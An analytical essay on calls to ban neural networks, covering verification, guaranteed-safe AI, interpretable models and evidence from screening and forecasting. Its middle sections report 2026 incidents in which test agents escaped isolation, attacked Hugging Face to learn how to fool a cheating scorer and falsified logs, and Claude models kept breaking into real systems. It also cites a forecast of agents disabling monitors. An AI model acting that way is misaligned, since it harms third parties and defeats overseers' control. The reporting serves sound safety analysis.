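People who say that control is impossible often appeal to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can always correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its output has a given property, unless every program's output has that property or none does.

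The proof starts by assuming that a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints the word ATTACK. P can be any program, such as one that searches for a number with a rare property and finishes only if it finds one. A second program runs P silently and prints ATTACK if and only if P finishes, so checking this second program would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

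The proof is the same whether P is a neural network, a payroll system or a few lines of code from a textbook. If Rice's theorem were a good reason to ban neural networks, it would be an equally good reason to ban all other software, including whatever replaced them.

Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print HELLO never prints ATTACK. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program, but engineers can build one that sometimes answers "can't tell" and use only the programs it passes. Formal methods take a similar approach.

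A tumour detector actually lies outside the theorem's reach. Its network does a fixed number of sums on each picture and stops, and the number of possible pictures is finite, so in principle a computer could check them all, though in practice there are far too many. An agent is a different matter. It can write and run other programs and keep notes as it goes, so asking what it will ever do can be about as hard as Turing's question. (Real computers have limited memory, so even here the theorem describes an idealised machine.)

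Proof also requires a precisely defined requirement, which is a separate problem from Rice's theorem. "Never prints ATTACK" is precise, but "never acts against people's interests" is no better defined than "correctly recognises a cat". A team could prove that a system meets its specification and still lose control of it because the specification left something out.

The mathematics leaves open whether a superintelligence can be controlled, but even a small chance of losing control is serious if the loss is permanent. If a system had a 1% chance each year of escaping control for good, the chance of getting through a century safely would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk instead began at 1% and engineers halved it every year, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the system ran. Rice's theorem doesn't establish which of these cases is closer to the truth.

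### The attack on Hugging Face

No AI system in 2026 is a superintelligence of the kind these writers fear, but several incidents that year bear on whether developers can set an agent's goals and keep control of it. In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems by giving a set of hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them reached the internet and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

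OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

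The incident seems to have started with exercises that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. The reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, which investigators could read, shows that they expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the effort.

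The agents organised themselves more than the investigators expected. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Many researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, though these were small, obvious trials. Some agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part.

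In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months, frontier agents will be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could bring later, stronger models under its influence and disable the monitoring meant to find it. This is a forecast, and only the beginning of the sequence it describes resembles anything that has happened. She also says that the agents in the incident were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

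OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between late June and 13 July. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Claude and the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and assured that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

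Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, realised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but it convinced itself that everything was a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

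In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which a wider search had found. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January. Anthropic's first review missed the batch of records that contained the incident, and the company went months without noticing it. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not detected the intrusions either.

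### Untrustworthy method or poor oversight

People who want a halt can cite much of this as evidence. Nobody at OpenAI wrote instructions to form a group, attack another company or falsify records. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the cheating. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by growing a system whose goals nobody chose. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". OpenAI had also used the term "warning shot", and it paused some of its training.

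The companies put more weight on circumstances. OpenAI acknowledges that its models were misaligned, but says it had left its usual safeguards out of these tests. When it later repeated the exercises on a similar model with its public chatbot's instructions and controls, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people in charge of the response had not learned of its significance. Anthropic called its July cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that no model had pursued a goal of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes all four incidents to a misconfiguration, and notes that the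 same partner had built all the tests.

Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton, who has written a history of people refusing machines, blames the companies more bluntly. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), he said that they had created the conditions in which an agent goes rogue. He added that talk of existential risk suits companies seeking investment, because it presents their product as immensely powerful. That may be true of the companies, but it hardly explains why Miotti and Browne want to shut down the companies' main project.

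Misconfiguration explains how the Claude models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after it recognised one. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction would still leave some cases among tens of thousands of agents. The company also tuned its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so they may do less well against something new. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

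Still, better oversight probably would have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Such measures have a fair chance of working against agents that rarely try to deceive people and whose reasoning is visible.

The incidents are therefore stronger evidence that developers can't reliably set an agent's goals than they are for the rest of the argument. They also show that behaviour changes with test conditions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on test results. They provide little evidence about irreversible failure, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents and lock away the main model's weights, and Anthropic ended its tests on the day it found the problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause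 investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants outsiders to study what "motives" lay behind the worst of them and how training produced those motives. Until somebody does that, nobody can say how much of the trouble comes from training itself and how much from the tasks and rewards companies chose.

None of this compares neural networks with an alternative. A hand-written planning program told to find a secret, but given no rule about where to look, might also end up on a real company's server. The program's owners could at least have checked beforehand whether it had such a rule.

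### Nielsen's withdrawn textbook

Michael Nielsen wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a free online textbook, between 2011 and 2015, when he expected human-level AI to be many decades away. He took it down in November 2026. In the notice that replaced it, Nielsen (2026) wrote that the leading AI companies were knowingly endangering humanity and that he did not want to help train people for their work, even in a very small way.

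Nielsen rejects a justification that people at these companies often give. They argue that if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and someone will build it regardless, a careful company that cuts the chance to 9% saves 80 million lives on average, since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. Nielsen replies that this holds only if the company actually lowers the risk, and that good intentions are no evidence that it does. He would put the burden of proof on the companies, and he thinks none would come close to persuading an independent jury. Among other things, he points out that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not guarantee safety.

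Nielsen's view of the danger differs from that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He regards loss of control to machines as one instance of a wider problem, that nature may contain technologies that are cheap to make, catastrophic in effect and impossible to defend against. His example is fire, since a match costs about a cent, but protecting society from fire takes hundreds of billions of dollars a year, along with laws, institutions and equipment built up over a long time. A superintelligence could discover far worse things much faster. He asks readers to imagine technology advancing a hundred times faster than before, so that nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, the ozone hole and climate change all arrive in 1901, with an equally hard set of problems in 1902 and another in 1903.

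On this account, it makes no difference whether people or machines use the discoveries. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would give destructive knowledge to anyone who asked for it or copied the results. Nielsen accepts that alignment matters, but he thinks it mostly makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up the race.

The weak point in Nielsen's argument is the assumption that defences won't speed up along with the threats. AI that designs a pathogen in a week might also design a vaccine in a week. But factories, clinical trials and treaties would not move a hundred times faster just because research did, and Nielsen stresses that defence is often much harder than attack and relies on different systems. He admits that he can't name the worst technologies in advance. This is understandable, since nobody can describe a discovery before making it, but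 it leaves sceptics with very little to test.

If he is right, replacing neural networks with systems whose reasoning people can read would not help. He says an intelligence's substrate doesn't matter, and a symbolic system that could explain every step of its reasoning would explain the dangerous discoveries too. His argument also makes it harder to exempt all narrow AI. A program that only designs molecules has no goals that would lead it to escape anyone's control, but it could find one of the technologies he fears.

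## The case for replacing neural networks with systems that can be checked

Nielsen thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous even if people could read its reasoning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also fears losing control, but he puts much of the blame on how companies now build AI. Speaking to safety researchers in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it implies that the AI already exists and people must then make it harmless, as if it were the contents of an alien spaceship that had landed. He wants engineers to make safe AI instead, meaning systems whose safety follows from how they are built.

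### Well-founded AI

Russell described one way of doing this, which he calls well-founded AI, in written evidence to the US Senate, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). Such a system is based on logic or probability, and engineers can work out how it will behave from its well-defined parts and how they fit together. This property is compositionality, which Boiten says neural networks lack.

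For example, a program for diagnosing flu might contain three numbers. At a certain clinic 5% of patients have flu, 80% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of everyone else has one. The laws of probability then give the chance that a patient with a fever has flu:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

A doctor who thinks 30% is too low can check which of the three numbers is wrong, and a programmer can change it without affecting the other two. Russell says that AI researchers worked roughly this way for most of the field's history, and that they could usually predict whether changing a design would improve it.

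Russell illustrates the present situation with an invented history of aviation. The industry breeds larger and larger birds until they can carry passengers, instead of developing the Wright brothers' machine. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress and get the regulations abolished. Russell argues that companies chose a technology that nobody can make confident safety claims about, and that this is their problem, not a reason to lower the standard.

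The comparison is a bit unfair, because aeroplanes worked and Russell admits that his alternatives mostly don't yet. In 2023 he told the Senate that methods for making AI safe by design were less developed than methods for patching it afterwards, and a year later he said he was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy something else. He expects researchers to develop provably safe AI eventually, and thinks governments could then require it. Until then he would rely on licensing and on making developers show that their products meet safety rules.

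### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks, and Russell were among the 17 researchers who proposed a more detailed design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They say that a guaranteed safe system needs three things. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do to its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

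They argue that a theory can achieve what trial and error can't. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

A warehouse robot makes a simple example. It moves along an aisle divided into numbered cells, and people work from cell 10 onwards. The world model has three rules:

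- Told to go forward, the robot moves one cell, or two if the floor is slippery.
- Told to stop, it stays where it is.
- Told to reverse, it moves back one cell or fails to move.

The specification is that the robot never enters cell 10 or any cell beyond it. A neural network chooses the commands, but a short program between the network and the wheels changes "forward" to "stop" whenever the robot is in cell 8 or 9.

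The robot starts outside the zone, in cell 9 or lower. From cell 7 or lower, it can move no further than cell 9. From cell 8 or 9, it can only stay put or go back. Every move that starts outside the zone therefore ends outside it, which proves that the robot never enters the zone.

The proof didn't require anyone to look inside the network, and it would be the same even if the network had a trillion weights or chose actions that would hit someone. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach doesn't depend on how developers produced the AI and can cover a system nobody can interpret. The design removes the need to trust the network, often without removing the network itself.

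### When the world model is wrong

The proof is only about the world model. If somebody spills oil and the robot slides three cells, it can go from cell 7 straight into the zone. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the robot takes one step a second and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 97%. Over a year of 250 shifts, it falls below 0.1%. The real risk would be much lower, since a skid in cell 2 hurts nobody, but the proof can't account for that unless the model covers such skids.

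To guarantee 99% for the year, engineers would need to know that the model is wrong less than about once in 700 million steps. By the rule for clean test runs, showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 70 years of watching one robot, or less than a year of watching 100 robots that never stopped. That is feasible for a warehouse but much harder when the surroundings include financial markets or a whole city.

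People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. If the forbidden zone moved with a worker, the model could treat a step of one cell in any direction as possible at any time, and the robot would have to stay far enough away to be safe in every case. In a crowded aisle, however, the only safe command might be to stop.

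One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI is one that can carry out complex plans reliably, and that such plans can only work in a world predictable enough to model. This seems only partly right, because a powerful AI might have an accurate model that no person can audit. They also concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. Their stronger argument is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

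### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI in late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into these ideas. David Dalrymple first ran its programme, Safeguarded AI. The plan was to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that companies should deploy it only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

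In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed the machine learning. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the skills he had planned to pay for. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

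ARIA has moved the programme's funding to tools that help AI agents write software and prove it correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects as the programme's latest awards. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though those in the first round will finish. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA changed direction before building the full system, so the original proposal still lacks the demonstration its supporters wanted, but this doesn't show that a gatekeeper would fail.

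Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, which his non-profit LawZero is developing in Montreal. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The system is meant to answer questions honestly without pursuing goals of its own, and it would also supervise agents that do.

Bengio wants the system to consider many explanations of the evidence at once and weigh each by its probability. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder that has a 90% chance of containing unneeded temporary files and a 10% chance of containing the only copy of a company's customer records. A system that considered only the likelier explanation would approve the request, while one that considered both would estimate a 10% chance of serious harm and block the request if the limit were 1%.

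Computing such probabilities exactly is usually impractical, so the approach trains a neural network to estimate them. More training should make the estimates more accurate, but the supervisor would matter most in unfamiliar situations, where networks tend to be confidently wrong. Bengio's proposal uses neural networks in a different way, so a ban on them would make it illegal.

By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for the design, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). It has since secured about C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, which will pay for more researchers and computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Scientist AI is now a well-funded research project, but nobody can yet buy it in place of a frontier model. Bengio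 doesn't want to race the existing companies, and in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* he calls for them to stop developing ever more capable systems.

### Credit scores, court records and other tables

Substitutes already exist for some uses of neural networks. The strongest example is the analysis of tabular data, such as a bank's records with a row for each customer and columns for income, debts and missed payments.

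Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model, and if it always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. She also thinks it is a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data is a table with meaningful columns.

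One of her examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret. A judge can easily see that the rules count youth and being male against a defendant, and can object.

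A readable model can also reveal a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and a neural network was the most accurate. But another model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed them. The researchers couldn't tell what else the network had learned, so they decided against using it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model for the same problem that adds up a separate score for each factor. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried, and a doctor could see the asthma score and remove it.

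Later comparisons mostly support Rudin on accuracy. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of this additive kind against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables of data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that methods based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, did better than neural networks on typical medium-sized tables. Neural networks have since improved. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that one called TabPFN beat the best tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

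But the most accurate tree methods add up the answers of hundreds of trees, and nobody can read the result. If a government banned neural networks from lending decisions, banks could switch to such a method with little loss of accuracy, and rejected customers would understand the decisions no better. Rudin's proposal avoids this problem because, for certain high-stakes decisions, she would forbid any black box where a readable model performs equally well. Her rule covers secret formulas and huge collections of trees as well as neural networks, and it doesn't apply to tasks for which no substitute exists.

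### Pictures, language and robots

Recognising images is one of those tasks. In the 2012 contest that Hinton's students won, programs had five guesses at the object in each photograph. The students' neural network failed on about 15% of photographs, and the best rival on about 26%. By 2015 the best networks failed on less than 4%. Most researchers then stopped working on the older methods, so nobody knows how good they might have become, but there is no sign they would have closed the gap. Rudin and her colleagues have built a more readable image classifier, which identifies a bird by pointing to parts of the photograph that resemble stored examples, but it is also a neural network.

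The gap is even wider in language. The traditional method is to count which words follow which. Russell told the Senate that text generated from counts of word pairs doesn't look much like English, and that using the three preceding words gives fairly grammatical text that wanders off the subject. In 2024, Liu and colleagues took counting much further with Infini-gram, which finds the longest run of words at the end of a passage that also appears in a collection of trillions of words, and looks at what came next there. In human-written text it guessed the next word or word fragment correctly 47% of the time. That is impressive for a lookup table, but Infini-gram can't follow instructions or hold a conversation. A hand-written program can sell a train ticket by chat if the customer sticks to the subject, but no non-neural program does what a general chatbot does.

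Hybrids have done better in robotics. In 2026, researchers at Tufts University tested a hybrid robot on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of blocks one at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. A symbolic planner chose the robot's moves, and learned skills carried them out. The researchers compared it with networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which it had not seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time.

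The result shows the advantage of a planner, which can use the same rules however many blocks the puzzle has. But the task suited it perfectly, because people know the rules of the Tower of Hanoi exactly and textbooks give a short procedure that solves it for any number of blocks. The tests also took place in simulation. Three blocks need at least seven moves and four need fifteen, but the extra moves alone would have lowered a 95% success rate only to about 90%, so something else also went wrong, even though the planner knew the rules. A robot tidying a child's bedroom has no such rules, and somebody would have to write or learn them.

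### Whether readable labels mean anything

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, denies that systems based on logic or probability are easier to interpret than neural networks. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he argues that they look readable because people have given their parts familiar names. If "flu" and "fever" in the flu program were renamed X and Y, the answer would still be 30%, because nothing in the arithmetic ties X to an illness. If the clinic's thermometers read high, the "fever" variable no longer means fever, and someone reading the program will not notice.

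Wentworth is right that a label proves nothing, but the owners of the flu program at least know what to check. They can test the thermometers, count the flu cases and correct whichever number is wrong. The owners of a neural network trained on the same patients have no such list. This advantage shrinks as models grow, because nobody can check a million labels by hand, particularly if a machine chose them. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty. One kind of specification they describe is written in formal logic but relies on neural components to connect its words to physical things. For example, there may be a perfect proof that a robot will never touch a person, but the robot could still depend on a neural network to identify people.

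The warehouse robot has this problem too. If it finds its position with a camera and a neural network, and the network mistakes cell 9 for cell 7, the short program will let it go forward. Engineers could use magnetic strips in the floor instead. This substitute for perception can be checked, but it depends on the company controlling the building.

### The bitter lesson

Another objection is that hand-built designs always lose in the end. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, made this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but general methods that could use more and more computing power eventually overtook their programs by a wide margin. If he is right, a country that insisted on well-founded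 AI would fall steadily further behind. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part of his own programme because general models were improving so fast, which looks like an example of the pattern Sutton described.

But Sutton's lesson is about hand-built knowledge, and he names learning and search as two methods that scale with computing power. Deep Blue won at chess mainly by search. Searching for a proof also benefits from more computing power, so the lesson could apply to systems that produce proofs too. Sutton was also writing about performance. Even if a trained network beats a readable program on average, an airline may not be able to show that the network is safe enough to fly a plane.

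Designers tend to keep neural networks for their performance and build something checkable around them. Russell notes that AlphaGo is a traditional game-playing program that searches through possible moves, using neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to judge positions. Scientist AI, the Tufts robot and Saba's proposed machine also contain neural networks. A ban on neural networks would therefore forbid most of the proposed replacements, unless it exempted networks with a separate check on their output.

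### The difficulty of specifying harm

A proof of safety needs a definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world. Ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most people with a headache and bad advice for many people with kidney disease, so no rule about the chatbot's words alone could separate harmful advice from harmless advice. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then somebody would have to read its beliefs from its weights. A rule based on a measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, would encourage the chatbot to behave like the agent that wore customers down.

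They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety requires people to specify what they want, and that AI could help by proposing definitions and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also suggest starting with properties that are easier to define. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it can't make certain pathogens.

Russell takes a similar position in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum. He calls "safe" too general and ill-defined to be a legal requirement, and would instead ask developers to prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the second of these. Yet even breaking in is hard to define mathematically. A security tester with permission and an intruder without it may send a server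 exactly the same commands, so the specification would have to include who had agreed to what.

### Networks that write programs and proofs

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Someone who wants to know whether 8,051 is prime may have to try many divisors, but if a neural network gives the factorization 83 × 97, a child can check the multiplication. It doesn't matter how the network found the answer, whether anyone understands it, or what it was trying to achieve.

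The same approach works for proofs. The network searches for a proof, and a small conventional program checks each line and rejects any invalid step. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for others to inspect in full. Hubert and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some of the proofs took days.

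Software is the more practical use, and the one Meyer has in mind. Engineers have known for years that proofs can make software much harder to attack. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years to cover roughly 8,700 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can do this work far faster, at a time when AI can also write more code than people can review.

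Some jobs come with a specification. When a company translates an old program into a safer language, it can specify that the new program must do what the old one did, though this may preserve the old one's mistakes. Proofs are also harder to cheat than tests. Dalrymple points out that a program can pass its tests by handling only the cases in them, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

Russell would go further and build AI systems whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation. He calls them formal oracles, and says they couldn't lie to or manipulate people, because every step has to follow from what people put in. He thinks they might still produce safer cars and better medicines if the only other options were shutting AI down or losing control of it.

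Checking can also fail when the specification is incomplete. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will approve it. The company also needed to say that the output must contain the same names as the input. People can spot this error in a one-line specification but might miss it in a thousand-page one, especially if an AI wrote it. Ammann expects that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people then have to examine with great care.

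Verification also relies on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Russell says that engineers who made AI safe by construction wouldn't have to test it. But Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for ARIA's current cybersecurity funding, says that a separate team will attack each system after its makers have verified it.

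## The case against banning neural networks

Opponents of a ban first point out that trained networks already do useful work on tasks nobody can specify precisely, such as spotting a tumour. A fair estimate of the harm from a ban would compare the network with its best possible replacement. If a hospital could replace the network with something nearly as good, patients would lose very little.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

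The best evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but there are too few radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software, Transpara, as a neural network. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and two read those that scored 10.

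Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the group with AI support than in the group without it, while radiologists did 44% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a difference of one cancer for about every 700 women.

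A programme can raise its detection rate by finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. Chance could explain that difference, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had aimed to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the false-alarm rate was the same.

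At those detection rates, AI support found roughly 75 extra cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Two years of follow-up is also too short to show whether anyone lived longer. Still, this large randomised trial, funded by the Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies, is much better evidence than most AI products have.

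Non-neural software is a weak substitute. Older detection software relied mainly on features that engineers had chosen by hand. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that it brought no improvement across some 625,000 American mammograms. The realistic alternative to a neural network is a second radiologist. Transpara has limits too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers that screening had caught, but still to fewer than half of the interval cancers.

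### Weather, proteins and driverless cars

Weather forecasting has the strongest non-neural substitute. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural model called AIFS. It learned from decades of past weather, and the centre checks its forecasts against what happens. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures over its physics-based model, with about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But it kept the physics-based model, and AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that the physics-based system helps to produce. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that the physics-based model still beat several leading neural ones on record heat, cold and wind. A ban would make forecasts somewhat worse and use much more energy, but the physics-based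 model would still produce them.

Biologists would lose more from a ban. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no one can fit a program to the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, had a typical error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best entry, which also used neural networks, had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. The non-neural alternative is a laboratory experiment that can take months or years for one protein, whereas DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million. Biologists still have to check the important predictions, and knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine.

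The evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which sells rides in them. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for people driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. Waymo has since reported similar results over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Deaths are too rare to compare over these distances. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule for test runs without failures, a company would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better than human drivers. Averages can also hide particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses.

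The best alternative to a neural network does not have to be another computer program. No non-neural system can perceive a street well enough to replace the neural networks in Waymo's cars, but a government that wants fewer road deaths can also lower speed limits or rebuild junctions.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Neural networks came into use because they work, although nobody can fully explain how. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this has a precedent, because people knew that steam engines worked long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but physicists did not work out thermodynamics until around 1850. A rule against machines that no one could explain would have prevented most of Britain's industrial revolution.

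Ball goes on to argue for research into how networks work, rather than concluding that understanding is unnecessary. Others use the comparison to argue that performance is enough, but the history of steam only partly supports that claim.

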